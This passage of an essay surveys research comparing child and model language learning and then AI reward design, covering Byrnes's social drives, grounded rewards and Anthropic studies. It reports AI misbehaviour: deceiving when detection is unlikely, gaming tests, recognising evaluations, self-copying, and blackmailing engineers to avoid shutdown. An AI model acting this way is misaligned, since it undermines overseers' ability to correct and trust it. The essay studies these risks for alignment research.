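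That is a fair reading of the rarer constructions, but they also claim that consistently high scores take more text than a person ever encounters. In the third round, however, Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of words. More text alone therefore doesn't seem to close the gap with people on that test, and some of the gap may come from the test itself.

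The models also seem to learn differently from children. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Either speech to children contains as much grammatical information as an encyclopedia, or children use something in it that the models don't, such as who is speaking and what that person is looking at. Presenting easier text first was the most popular approach in the third round, as in earlier ones, but it has not consistently improved results when people choose the order. The best entries instead changed the architecture or the training objective.

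### Putting a prior into the starting weights

A network could also start with a bias towards language-like patterns. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) gave a network this bias without writing any rules of grammar into it. Their paper, *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, appeared in Nature Communications in 2025.

They began with a program that invents tiny artificial languages by combining a few operations, such as "put these in order", "choose one of these" and "repeat one or more times". Repeating AB gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, which resembles the way English stacks up phrases in "under the vase on the table in the library". The program produces languages with short definitions more often than ones with long definitions. This is the prior. The transfer then goes as follows:

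1. Draw a language at random from the program, and generate some strings for training and others for testing.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the starting weights of the original network so that a new copy would do better after the same training.
5. Discard the copy and repeat with another language, for thousands of languages.

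If the copy takes a single training step, the adjustment is:

θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ))

Here θ is the starting weights, L_train and L_test are the errors on the two sets of strings, ∇ gives the direction in which an error rises fastest, and α and β set the step sizes. The expression in brackets is the copy's weights after training. The rule therefore adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error after training, rather than the error before it.

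A network with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the right value is 8 in half the tasks and 12 in the other half, and that each lesson moves the weight halfway to the right value. Starting from 0, one lesson moves it to 4 or 6, leaving an error of 4 or 6. Starting from 10, one lesson moves it to 9 or 11, leaving an error of only 1. Repeatedly adjusting the starting weight would move it to 10.

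McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 artificial languages that they had kept out of this process. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as an existing Bayesian program to do equally well, while the prepared network came close to the program's efficiency. The prepared network also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the program took up to seven days.

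The benefit for English was small. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better.) The gap was wider with a small network and one thirty-second of the text (51.2 against 57.4), as expected, since a prior should matter more when there is less data. The prepared network also handled repeated structures better, such as long strings of "on the chair in the room by the kitchen". Without those items, its advantage on one of the grammar tests almost vanished (73.3% against 73.2%).

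Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that the network has no prior, because only its starting point has changed. Suppose misleading examples suggest a weight of 20. A learner that gives its prior of 10 and the examples equal weight will settle at 15, however long it studies the same examples. The network starts at 10 but moves closer to 20 with each lesson, reaching 15 after one and 19.7 after five.

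The original training had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued the training, errors on new strings rose. They also tested a language in which each string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The network had trained on 1,000 strings with up to 16 of each letter, and it correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 of each. It always failed on longer strings, whereas the Bayesian program had learned a rule that works for any length.

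The criticism about overfitting is persuasive. The failure at length 39 matters less for a model of human learning, because most people lose track of a sentence after three nested clauses ("The rat the cat the dog chased bit died"). Even a prior that works only briefly could help a child who hears a construction a few times. But McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that children have this prior, and its small effect on English gives little reason to think they need it.

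### What trillions of words can't show

Chomsky's argument that some knowledge of grammar is innate is based on how little language a child hears. A commercial language model trained on ten trillion words has had 100,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old, so a construction that a child might meet twice could appear 200,000 times in its training text. Some researchers have argued that these models refute Chomsky because they write fluent, grammatical English. Their fluency shows that a general learner can acquire grammar from a very large body of text, which was not obvious before, but it doesn't show that the evidence a child gets is enough.

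Similarities between trained models and adult brains don't settle the question either. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that models can predict people's brain responses even after a developmentally realistic amount of training. This makes such models more interesting to neuroscientists, but two learners can start with different biases and still end up with similar representations.

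The amount of text a model trains on may also affect more than its grammar. Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without changes to their weights. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a child hears. Children can also learn new games from a few examples, so they must acquire the ability in some other way or be born with part of it.

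### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

If evolution gives children a head start, comparing a newborn with an untrained network may be unfair. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, thinks that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict human text, makes up for the missing evolution. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, much as an untrained reinforcement learner begins with random actions. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because engineers can't rerun evolution but can train models on text from the internet.

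The comparison explains well why pretraining makes later learning possible. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a system already sometimes produces. A network that picked ten words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would produce a particular ten-word answer once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts earns rewards often enough to learn from them.

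Sutton rejects even this. In the interview with Patel, he argued that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, which later experience can check. In his view, predicting text has no goal, so there is no right thing for the model to say and no truth for it to guess at. This is a reasonable criticism of a model that only imitates text. It is weaker when a second stage of training rewards correct answers, because those rewards check the model's guesses. Sutton accepted that a system can have a real goal in mathematics.

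He also argued from history that starting from human knowledge isn't harmful in principle, but that researchers who did so became attached to it and lost to those who didn't. AlphaZero, which saw no human games, beat the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from them. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world and that animals don't start from nothing either. Sutton's prediction may yet come true, but at the end of 2026 the strongest general-purpose systems still start from human text.

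The comparison between pretraining and evolution is much weaker as a description of what evolution did. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, passes on about 2,000 gigabytes to the next stage of training, so it can keep a vast number of particular facts that would never fit through the genomic bottleneck. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm, natural selection, from the inner algorithm it edits, which runs in the brain. Human engineers design a language model's learning algorithm and pretraining only runs it, so in that respect pretraining is more like the learning of a single, extremely long life.

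Pretraining is also much like culture, since text records what people learned, including how long to soak cassava. A pretrained model can repeat such advice without having ancestors that went hungry or fell ill. Sutton regards culture as a small addition to trial and error, and told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. His view fits traits people share with other mammals, such as hunger and curiosity, better than skills no individual could work out alone.

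Zebras evolved motives as well as the ability to run. A foal is born with hunger, fear and a tendency to stay near its mother, and these guide its learning for the rest of its life. A pretrained model has learned from descriptions of all three, but its designers still have to choose the reward for the next stage of training.

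## Designing an AI's reward function on the human model

People show that learning from at least one set of rewards can produce decent motives. They start with pain, hunger and perhaps a liking for company, and most come to care what happens to at least a few others, even when they gain nothing by it. This should encourage AI designers, but the evidence comes from human brains that develop slowly among equals, and some people never seem to care about anybody else.

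AI researchers also use the human case as a warning that a system may not pursue the objective it was optimised for. Natural selection favoured reproduction for millions of years, yet humans invented contraception, which lets them have sex without reproducing.

### The evolution analogy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of this warning, which has four steps:

1. Selection "scored" our ancestors only on fitness.
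2. It produced people who mostly don't want fitness. They want things like sex, affection and status, and when contraception let them have sex without children, many of them used it.
3. Training a neural network is similar, because it changes a system according to its results without directly choosing what the system wants.
4. So a trained network may also want something other than what its trainers scored, and the difference may show only when circumstances change.

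Selection has no aims, so the first step is shorthand, though harmless. The second step is true, but calling it a failure is odd. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, rewarding fitness itself did not produce the most fitness, and an ancestor who wanted only descendants would probably have left fewer of them. Contraception therefore shows that wants which served reproduction well in one environment can serve it badly in another, not that selection missed a goal. This offers designers little comfort, because they too may choose a reward that gives good results in testing and bad ones later.

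Quintin Pope, who co-developed shard theory, rejects the third step. He argues that selection acted on genes, not values. Genes set up rewards and learning rules, and each person's values formed later, through learning. Genes get one round of selection per generation, or about 12,000 rounds in the 300,000 years our species has existed, whereas a brain adjusts itself all day. Training adjusts a network's connections in response to what the network has just done, so it is more like a childhood than like evolution. Pope adds that a hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller have similar genes but learned from different experiences, much like two networks trained on different data. He therefore doesn't count contraception as a case of a mind that has finished learning and then behaves differently in new surroundings.

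Pope is right about the mechanism, so the example of contraception can't be applied directly to neural networks. But learning within one lifetime can also produce goals that depart from the reward. Byrnes's essay *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Their reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but they judge the plan by their learned value function, which rates addiction as bad. Some people even change their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is wise for the person, but a designer relying on the reward to control them would have lost control. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the argument for it doesn't depend on an analogy with natural selection.

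A forum essay, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, challenges the warning on different grounds. People pursue prestige through decades-long careers that no ancestor could have imagined, and on internet forums where they can't see each other's faces. So evolution apparently did attach a lasting motive to an abstract idea. Several readers objected. One thought that people have a loose collection of status-related motives with no single target. Another suspected that we use the word "status" for whatever people turned out to want, and pointed out that learning about status in other primates doesn't make anyone want more grooming. The author later called the post badly written and narrowed its claim to a rebuttal of the idea that evolution could never have instilled an abstract goal such as fitness because it could reward only things close to the senses.

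That narrower claim seems right, but it doesn't help designers much, because they have to pick a target in advance and then hit it, whereas nobody picked status in advance. Byrnes commented that the brain's method works for social goals because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the idea of being happy, and that it wouldn't work for an arbitrary concept like fitness.

### Byrnes's programme

Byrnes has spent several years trying to work out which human rewards produce kindness, hoping that engineers could write a similar reward function for AI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes his progress. He assumes that someone will eventually build brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can invent technologies and run complex projects by learning in roughly the way a brain does. He calls this kind of learning actor-critic model-based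 reinforcement learning. The system learns continually. One part learns to predict what will happen, another proposes plans, and the value function, or critic, scores those plans by their expected reward.

In the scenario Byrnes considers, one group already has such a system, which is powerful and ruthless. The system needs little computing power, rivals are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to pause AI development have failed. The group then asks him what reward function to write. These assumptions are strong, and they explain why he seriously considers some plans he expects to fail. His analysis of the rewards doesn't depend on these assumptions.

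In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that researchers have neglected the question of what an AI's reward should be. A program like AlphaZero that gets +1 for winning a board game becomes superhuman at winning, but the same program becomes superhuman at losing if a programmer swaps the signs. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, he says, typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Neuroscientists interested in AI similarly tend to study how the brain learns from rewards while ignoring the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks the rewards originate.

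### Rewards that see behaviour and rewards that read thoughts

Almost every reward function in the technical literature depends only on what a system visibly does or on the state of the world. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist". He thinks they will eventually teach a capable learner to scheme, because they penalize lying only when it is detected.

Suppose an AI gains 1 unit of reward for each lie and loses 10 whenever its overseers catch one. If they catch 20% of its lies, the average reward per lie is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, and the AI learns to be honest. If it gets better at lying and they catch only 5%, the average rises to 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.5, and the same reward function trains it to tell lies that are hard to catch.

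A reward function with access to the AI's plans could penalise the intention to deceive, even if no one would ever find out. Few AI systems have rewards that depend on the learner's internal state, but Pak and colleagues' virtual chicks are one example. They were rewarded for input they found hard to predict, so their reward depended on what they expected as well as what they did. Byrnes believes human social rewards also work this way, with the learned predictors described earlier, called thought assessors, signalling to the brainstem roughly what a person is thinking about. That would explain why a person can feel ashamed of a plan before acting on it, or feel a burst of pleasure on realising that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

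The design of a reward function affects what a learner comes to want. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, rather than pride in following them.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of social reward. Which one a person feels depends on whether they regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

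| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good when they are pleased with me and bad when they are not |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: it feels good to upset them |

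If the schoolgirl sees a friend crying over a lost bracelet, sympathy reward makes her want the crying to stop. If the friend is crying because of something she said, approval reward makes her want to be forgiven. The brain circuit is still hypothetical, but designers could try these rewards in an AI even if brains work differently.

An AI with only sympathy reward would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, whatever they preferred. Byrnes thinks that if such an AI were powerful, it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. *Social drives 1* (2025) finds traces of the same desire in people. Sympathy gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and it may have helped doctors justify lobotomies.

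Approval reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame, follow norms and want status. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that it also produces pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans gets a little reward from wearing them alone at home, because he briefly imagines his friends seeing him. Imagined approval is much weaker than real approval, but it is always available, and Byrnes guesses that some people imagine it 10,000 times a day. Over the years, the traits their friends admire become part of how they see themselves.

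Approval reward does not by itself ensure good behavior, because it leads people to adopt whatever traits their friends admire, whether honesty or ruthlessness. It also produces sycophants, and a powerful AI that wanted human admiration might find it easiest to alter our brains so that we admired it.

The two drives might correct each other. Sympathy gives the AI a reason to care how people's lives go, and the desire for approval gives it a reason to respect their wishes and follow their norms. Most people don't drug their unhappy friends, and Byrnes thinks this is because the desire for approval usually outweighs sympathy. But he finds the effects of approval reward hard to predict, and the effects of combining the two even harder.

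### What to leave out

Byrnes would leave out the two rewards for hurting enemies by fixing the circuit so that the AI treats everyone as a friend. An AI wouldn't need spite to stop a bully, because sympathy for the victim and ordinary planning would be enough. But on his theory, people recognise a feeling in someone else by briefly simulating it, so an AI with no capacity for spite might misread spiteful people. He suggests that designers may have to include a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the AI to recognise feelings. He also sees no use for loneliness, lust or the wish to be feared.

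Status-seeking is harder to remove. Byrnes lists it among the human traits we probably don't want in an AGI, but he also says it comes from approval reward, which he wants to keep. Designers could choose whose approval the AI wants, but they couldn't simply remove its wish to be admired.

Leaving out the enemy rewards might affect how an AI comes to enforce norms. A reader of *Social drives 2* asked how approval could lead anyone to punish rule-breakers before people had learned that punishing them wins approval. Byrnes answered that it starts with ordinary anger. When Beth's wish for sushi might keep Alice from getting pizza, Alice begins to treat Beth as an enemy, and onlookers learn that anger at an act means disapproval of it. An AI that regarded everyone as a friend could learn this pattern by watching people, but it would never start the process itself. That may be an advantage, since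 few people would want an AI that enjoyed enforcing norms.

To build these rewards, engineers would first need to find the AI's concepts of human feelings and label them so that the reward function could use them. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI learn these concepts from video and then searching its network for them. The AI would also have to pay attention to people, which it might do if this were mildly rewarding. Watching videos could train sympathy but not approval, because nobody in a video is thinking about the viewer. For approval, the AI would have to talk with real people who react to what it does, and its designers could choose whom it admires.

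### Whom the AI would care about

An AI with sympathy reward might apply it to the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria, or waste resources on the comfort of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks inborn responses to cues such as faces and voices reliably lead people to sympathize with family members and not with bacteria. Sympathy for cases in between, such as flies, varies from person to person and can change when someone's friends begin to care about them.

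Small errors in an AI's reward function could matter a great deal if the AI can create the things it cares about. Suppose it has a thousandth as much sympathy for a simulated character as for a person. If it could run ten trillion such characters, together they would count for as much as 10¹³ × 0.001 = 10¹⁰ people, more than the roughly eight billion alive.

Sympathy reward also gives a learner a reason to care about fewer people. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop the feeling. People also look away, tell themselves the sufferer is fine, or come to see them as unimportant, an enemy or less than a person. Byrnes is more puzzled that people don't always do this. He suggests that anxiety forces their attention back to the suffering, and that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, which is a case of approval reward. An AI with strong sympathy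 reward and weak approval reward might therefore become callous because it found seeing others suffer so unpleasant.

Engineers can already build good detectors for human faces and speech, so they could probably give the AI a reasonable starting point for whom to care about. Byrnes would tune it to care about people and rely on their concern to protect animals, though he offers this only as a gut feeling. The choice is risky for animals, given how people treat many of them. It is harder to keep the AI from changing whom it cares about as it continues to learn.

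### Good behaviour when nobody can check

Byrnes kept changing his mind for a long time about whether approval reward works only among equals. He presents the problem as an argument between his own pessimistic and optimistic views.

The pessimist argues that Byrnes's own honesty depends on the risk of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which works because he might really get caught. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody could detect, and then it would never picture getting caught. A reader of the *6 reasons* essay raised a similar worry, pointing out that people mostly have to earn approval honestly because other people are hard to fool.

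The optimist replies that some people want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them, so this kind of pride gives no reason to seize power over the audience. When Byrnes looks more closely at his own case, he finds that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, but hardly minds annoying people with an opinion he is sure of. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct.

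This is a good reply to the claim that virtue is always fear of exposure, but it leaves open whether the pride would last. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that approval reward makes people reluctant to break norms in secret "at least in the short term". He compares this reluctance to the unease of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even though the spider can't get out. But unease can fade with experience. If the AI's learned prediction of disapproval starts at −1 and each undetected lie moves it a tenth of the way towards zero, it will be about −0.12 after 20 lies.

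Designers could stop the prediction from updating, but Byrnes thinks that creates another problem. If the AI keeps learning from labelled examples of honesty, it will eventually learn to exploit the mislabelled cases. If the learning stops, the world and the AI's understanding of it will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He calls this a dilemma that also applies to people, and tentatively favours continuing to update.

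Byrnes also distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and comes to admire others who share his taste. The first route is dangerous for an AI because seeming honest wins as much approval as being honest, and is probably easier to learn. He prefers the second route. If an AI innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might grow proud of finding the truth and sharing it.

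He therefore currently favours building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people their options, without acting on its own. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. He is still unsure how the second route works in people. He also admits that an AI modelled on his own temperament might appeal to him because it is familiar. The plan's weakest step seems to be getting from an AI that enjoys understanding the world to one that honestly shares what it learns, since a selfish agent would also want to understand the world.

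### When the wish for happiness outweighs pride

The last of the three failures concerns the difference between desires about how the world ends up, such as wanting everyone to be happy, and desires about how one acts along the way, such as wanting to be honest or to leave people in control. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an AI that wants humans to remain in control. An AI that only wanted them to end up in control could take power now and hand it back later.

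Byrnes wants an AI to have both kinds, but his pessimist fears that the first would eventually override the second. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist answers that an AI proud of its conduct could notice this pattern and object to it. Human norms drift because nobody controls them, but a single powerful AI could plan ahead to protect what it values. The pessimist finds this vague, and Byrnes partly agrees.

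He then argues more generally that an AI with an extremely strong sympathy reward would care only about pleasure, while one with an extremely weak sympathy reward would hardly care about people's happiness. So there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without overriding everything else.

The safe range can change as the AI becomes more capable, which weakens this argument. Suppose the AI scores each plan as w × happiness + pride, where w is the strength of its sympathy.

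| Plan | Happiness | Pride | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people live as they choose | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Drug everyone with today's methods | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| Drug everyone with much better methods | 1,000 | −50 | 450 |

With today's methods, the AI drugs people only if w is above 55/90, or about 0.61, so a setting of 0.5 looks safe. With the better methods, the threshold drops to 55/990, or about 0.06. Even thorough testing at 0.5 with today's methods would not have revealed the danger. The designer could avoid this by making some acts so shameful that no amount of happiness could outweigh them, but would then have to make sure the AI recognised those acts in every new form.

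Byrnes concludes that the failure is possible but not inevitable, and that nobody yet knows the right balance. Humans are a somewhat reassuring example, since most wouldn't force a stranger into a machine that produced constant pleasure. But people have never had the power to do this to everyone, so their restraint hasn't been tested in that situation.

### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also expect reinforcement learning to become central, but they look for rewards in the world rather than in human instincts. They argue that AI has relied too much on human data and judgement. If an expert rates cake recipes without baking them, the AI can never discover a recipe better than the expert can appreciate. If people eat the cake and say whether they liked it, the reward is "grounded" in what happened. Other grounded signals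 include exam results, heart rate, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels. They cite AlphaProof, a program that started from about 100,000 human-derived proofs and generated 100 million more with a proof checker.

A single signal of this kind would be a poor guide for a general assistant, so one proposal is to use a learned reward function. A neural network takes in the AI's interactions with the user and the world, and combines the available signals into one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on step count, heart rate and sleep. If the user reports being exhausted, the network could put less weight on steps and more on sleep.

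In the notation of the optimal reward problem, the designer looks for

φ* = argmax_φ E[U(h)], where h comes from an agent that learns to maximise r_φ

Here φ stands for the settings of the reward network, r_φ is the reward it gives, h is what happens to the user, and U(h) is the user's satisfaction. User satisfaction replaces reproductive success. This setup also brings back the evolution analogy in a form that Pope's reply doesn't cover, because an outer process does choose the rewards and an inner learner forms its own motives from them.

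Silver and Sutton think this arrangement has safety benefits. An AI that began turning the Earth into paperclips would alarm people, and the reward network could then adjust before the AI finished. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any AI that tries to improve itself. They accept that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, that non-human reasoning may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

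Byrnes calls the treatment of rewards in Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" "cursory and flawed", though he gives them credit for having a proposal at all. His first main objection is that an AI can earn reward in ways the designer didn't intend, which researchers call specification gaming. A program rewarded for passing software tests can replace them with tests that always pass, and an AI rewarded for good feedback could threaten the people who give it. His second is that the AI judges a new plan by its learned value function, and the reward can correct that judgement only after the AI has acted. If the plan is to copy itself onto the internet or rewrite its own reward, the correction comes too late.

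User feedback can still be useful despite these objections. Byrnes himself expects companies to train out flagrant lying and cheating in the usual way, by noticing and penalising it. Feedback works on mistakes that people can see and that leave them able to respond. The paperclip example assumes both conditions hold, but a capable AI that benefits from satisfied users has a reason to hide its mistakes. Silver and Sutton compare their method to the way people set goals for one another and adjust them when somebody games the system. That comparison is fair for today's assistants, but people who set goals for one another usually have roughly equal power.

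Human social rewards have these problems too. Byrnes's approval reward also starts from other people's reactions, so it needs some way to track honesty when those reactions don't. His proposal is more promising here because the reward can depend on the AI's thoughts, but it is also much further from something an engineer could build.

### The "sweet lesson" and the language-model objection

Adam Marblestone thinks neuroscientists could help close that gap. In Asterisk, he argues for a "sweet lesson" of neuroscience alongside Sutton's bitter one, which is that brains contain their own teachers as well as learners, and AI researchers should find out how those teachers work. The brain maps he proposes could show which signals make one species friendlier than another. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that the maternal instinct makes him more hopeful about AI, because it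 lets a baby strongly influence a much more capable mother. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn that remark into a research programme, though still a speculative one.

The case is reasonable as an argument for research, since the brain's training signals are poorly understood and may include tricks that no engineer would think of. Marblestone warns, however, that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. He also accepts that Byrnes's model has little bearing on AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

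Byrnes doubts that they will be. He argued in 2025 that a person can learn to drive in about a week with minimal instruction, whereas driverless cars took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Readers replied that the learner also benefits from evolution, years of everyday experience, and roads that engineers have redesigned for human drivers over more than a century. This reply is strong, and today's leading systems are still trained first on human text. On present evidence, the brain-like AGI that Byrnes is planning for is possible and worth preparing for, but it is not the obvious default.

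If language models remain the main route, the details of Byrnes's hypothalamic circuit may never matter to engineers, but some of his analysis still would. Companies also train language models by reinforcement, often using a second model to grade answers against written principles. A grader that receives only the answer has the same difficulty distinguishing honesty from undetected lying. Byrnes thinks his argument about scheming would apply fully to a future language model if most of its abilities came from reinforcement learning.

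Language models differ most from the AGI Byrnes imagines in where their social behaviour comes from. A brain-like AGI would have no approval reward unless somebody programmed it in, whereas a language model already acts somewhat as if it had one, because it learned to imitate people who do. Optimists take this as a sign that alignment may be manageable, while pessimists expect the resemblance to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to become that powerful.

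## Giving AI systems values through human text

Language models pick up much of human social behaviour before anyone rewards them for it. Anthropic trains its Claude models to be warm and to have a good character, but thinks human-like behaviour is largely the default in such systems. Claude once promised to bring the company's staff their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, which presumably nobody trained it to say. If a model can learn conventions of dress from human text, it may also be able to learn decency, much as a child takes in the values of a culture. Designers could then avoid much of the work of writing social drives into a reward function.

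### Are values mostly learned concepts?

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks most human values are concepts that people learn from their culture, largely through language. Millidge calls the theory speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. The argument has three steps:

1. The cortex learns mainly by prediction, without reward, as a language model does in pretraining. People talk constantly about how others behave, so anyone who grows up among them forms clear concepts of fairness, loyalty and so on.
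2. A concept becomes attractive or repellent partly through its associations. If fairness keeps coming up alongside things that already seem good, it begins to seem good as well.
3. Hunger and cold give a comfortable person little guidance about how to spend the day. People in that position ask what they should do, and their culture supplies the answer.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a brain represents each concept as a pair of numbers and uses only the first to judge how good the thing is. Kindness is (1, 0) and recycling is (0.2, 1), so kindness scores 1 and recycling scores 0.2. If people keep mentioning the two together, a brain that learns by prediction will start to represent them more similarly. Recycling might move to (0.8, 0.6), which would raise its score to 0.8 even though recycling was never rewarded. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way.

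Values would then depend only loosely on innate drives. A model trained on similar text should form similar value concepts, and its designers could leave out the appetites that often lead people to act against their values. Millidge gave early evidence for this in 2023, noting that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. It seemed unlikely that anyone had rated such songs during training, so the model had probably extended a few judgements to associated ideas. This suggests that values can generalise well beyond the feedback, including in ways the trainers may not have intended.

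Byrnes disputes the third step. A person who is warm and fed still wants to impress friends, and he puts that desire in the same category as hunger. In his theory, the cortex can learn the concept of a value, but the motivation to act on it ultimately comes from innate rewards. An anthropologist, for example, can understand the rules of a blood feud perfectly without wanting revenge. Byrnes also borrows an example from Scott Alexander, in which a person sincerely intends to study Swahili but never does, because thinking about studying it is rewarding and actually studying it is not.

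Byrnes probably has the better account of people. If pride and shame appear in the first year, they come before a baby has learned much from language. Millidge accepts that gaining status is a primary reward, but adds that culture determines what earns it, so the same drive can produce a monk or a banker. That also seems right, and it means that the drive for status can motivate people to act on the values they learn. A language model may lack that source of motivation.

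Millidge and Byrnes disagree less in practice than they appear to. Millidge expects models to learn value concepts more or less automatically as they improve, but is much less sure that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue them. Byrnes says that if he expected language models to lead to AGI, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus and switch to something else.

### How a child and a model take in a norm

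Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think it is a mistake to compare these models with a child. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that we should see the models more as a new way for people to use what others have learned, like writing, print or markets, than as intelligent agents. On that view, asking whether a model shares our values is a bit like asking whether a library does, since a library can hold both a treatise on honesty and a swindler's memoirs without being committed to either.

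The schoolgirl might learn from particular people that she should hand in a lost purse. She tends to copy those who are successful or admired, and can ignore a classmate who boasts about keeping the money. Pretraining, by contrast, trains a model to imitate everyone in the text. Suppose the finder hands in the purse in 70% of stories and keeps it in 30%, and nothing at the start of a story shows which ending is coming. The model's penalty for each story is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual ending. Its average penalty is 0.61 if it gives the honest ending a probability of 70%, and 1.39 if it gives that ending 99%. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to portray people as neither more nor less honest than they are in its text, and to imitate a thief when the context calls for one.

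The girl also gets rewards as she learns. Her mother is pleased when she hands in the purse, and the girl may feel proud. In pretraining, a language model learns only from prediction errors, and rewards come later. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages of training. The first is pretraining on large amounts of web text, and the second uses higher-quality text and worked examples of reasoning. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results. Many of those scores depend on whether code runs or an answer is correct, not on whether the model is honest.

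The girl may still hand in the purse when nobody is watching, because she imagines someone's approval. But the sticker experiment showed that an audience matters a great deal to children. Models can also behave differently when they are observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, the best possible score. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests.

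A model may be easier to keep honest than a child in one respect. A child who keeps a lost purse and gets away with it learns from the experience, but a model can normally learn from undetected dishonesty only if it happens during training.

The description of models as cultural technologies fits pretraining well, but it fits less well after reinforcement learning, which changes a system according to the results of its own actions, as experience changes a child. Companies also now give these systems email accounts and software tools. Whether or not the systems are called cultural technologies, it matters which characters in their training text they act like.

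### Training on reasons and stories

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this and tested fixes. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any cases where the model used tools on its own. The researchers think that when the model met this unfamiliar situation, it continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story, and in such stories an AI often turns against people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

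The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
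| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

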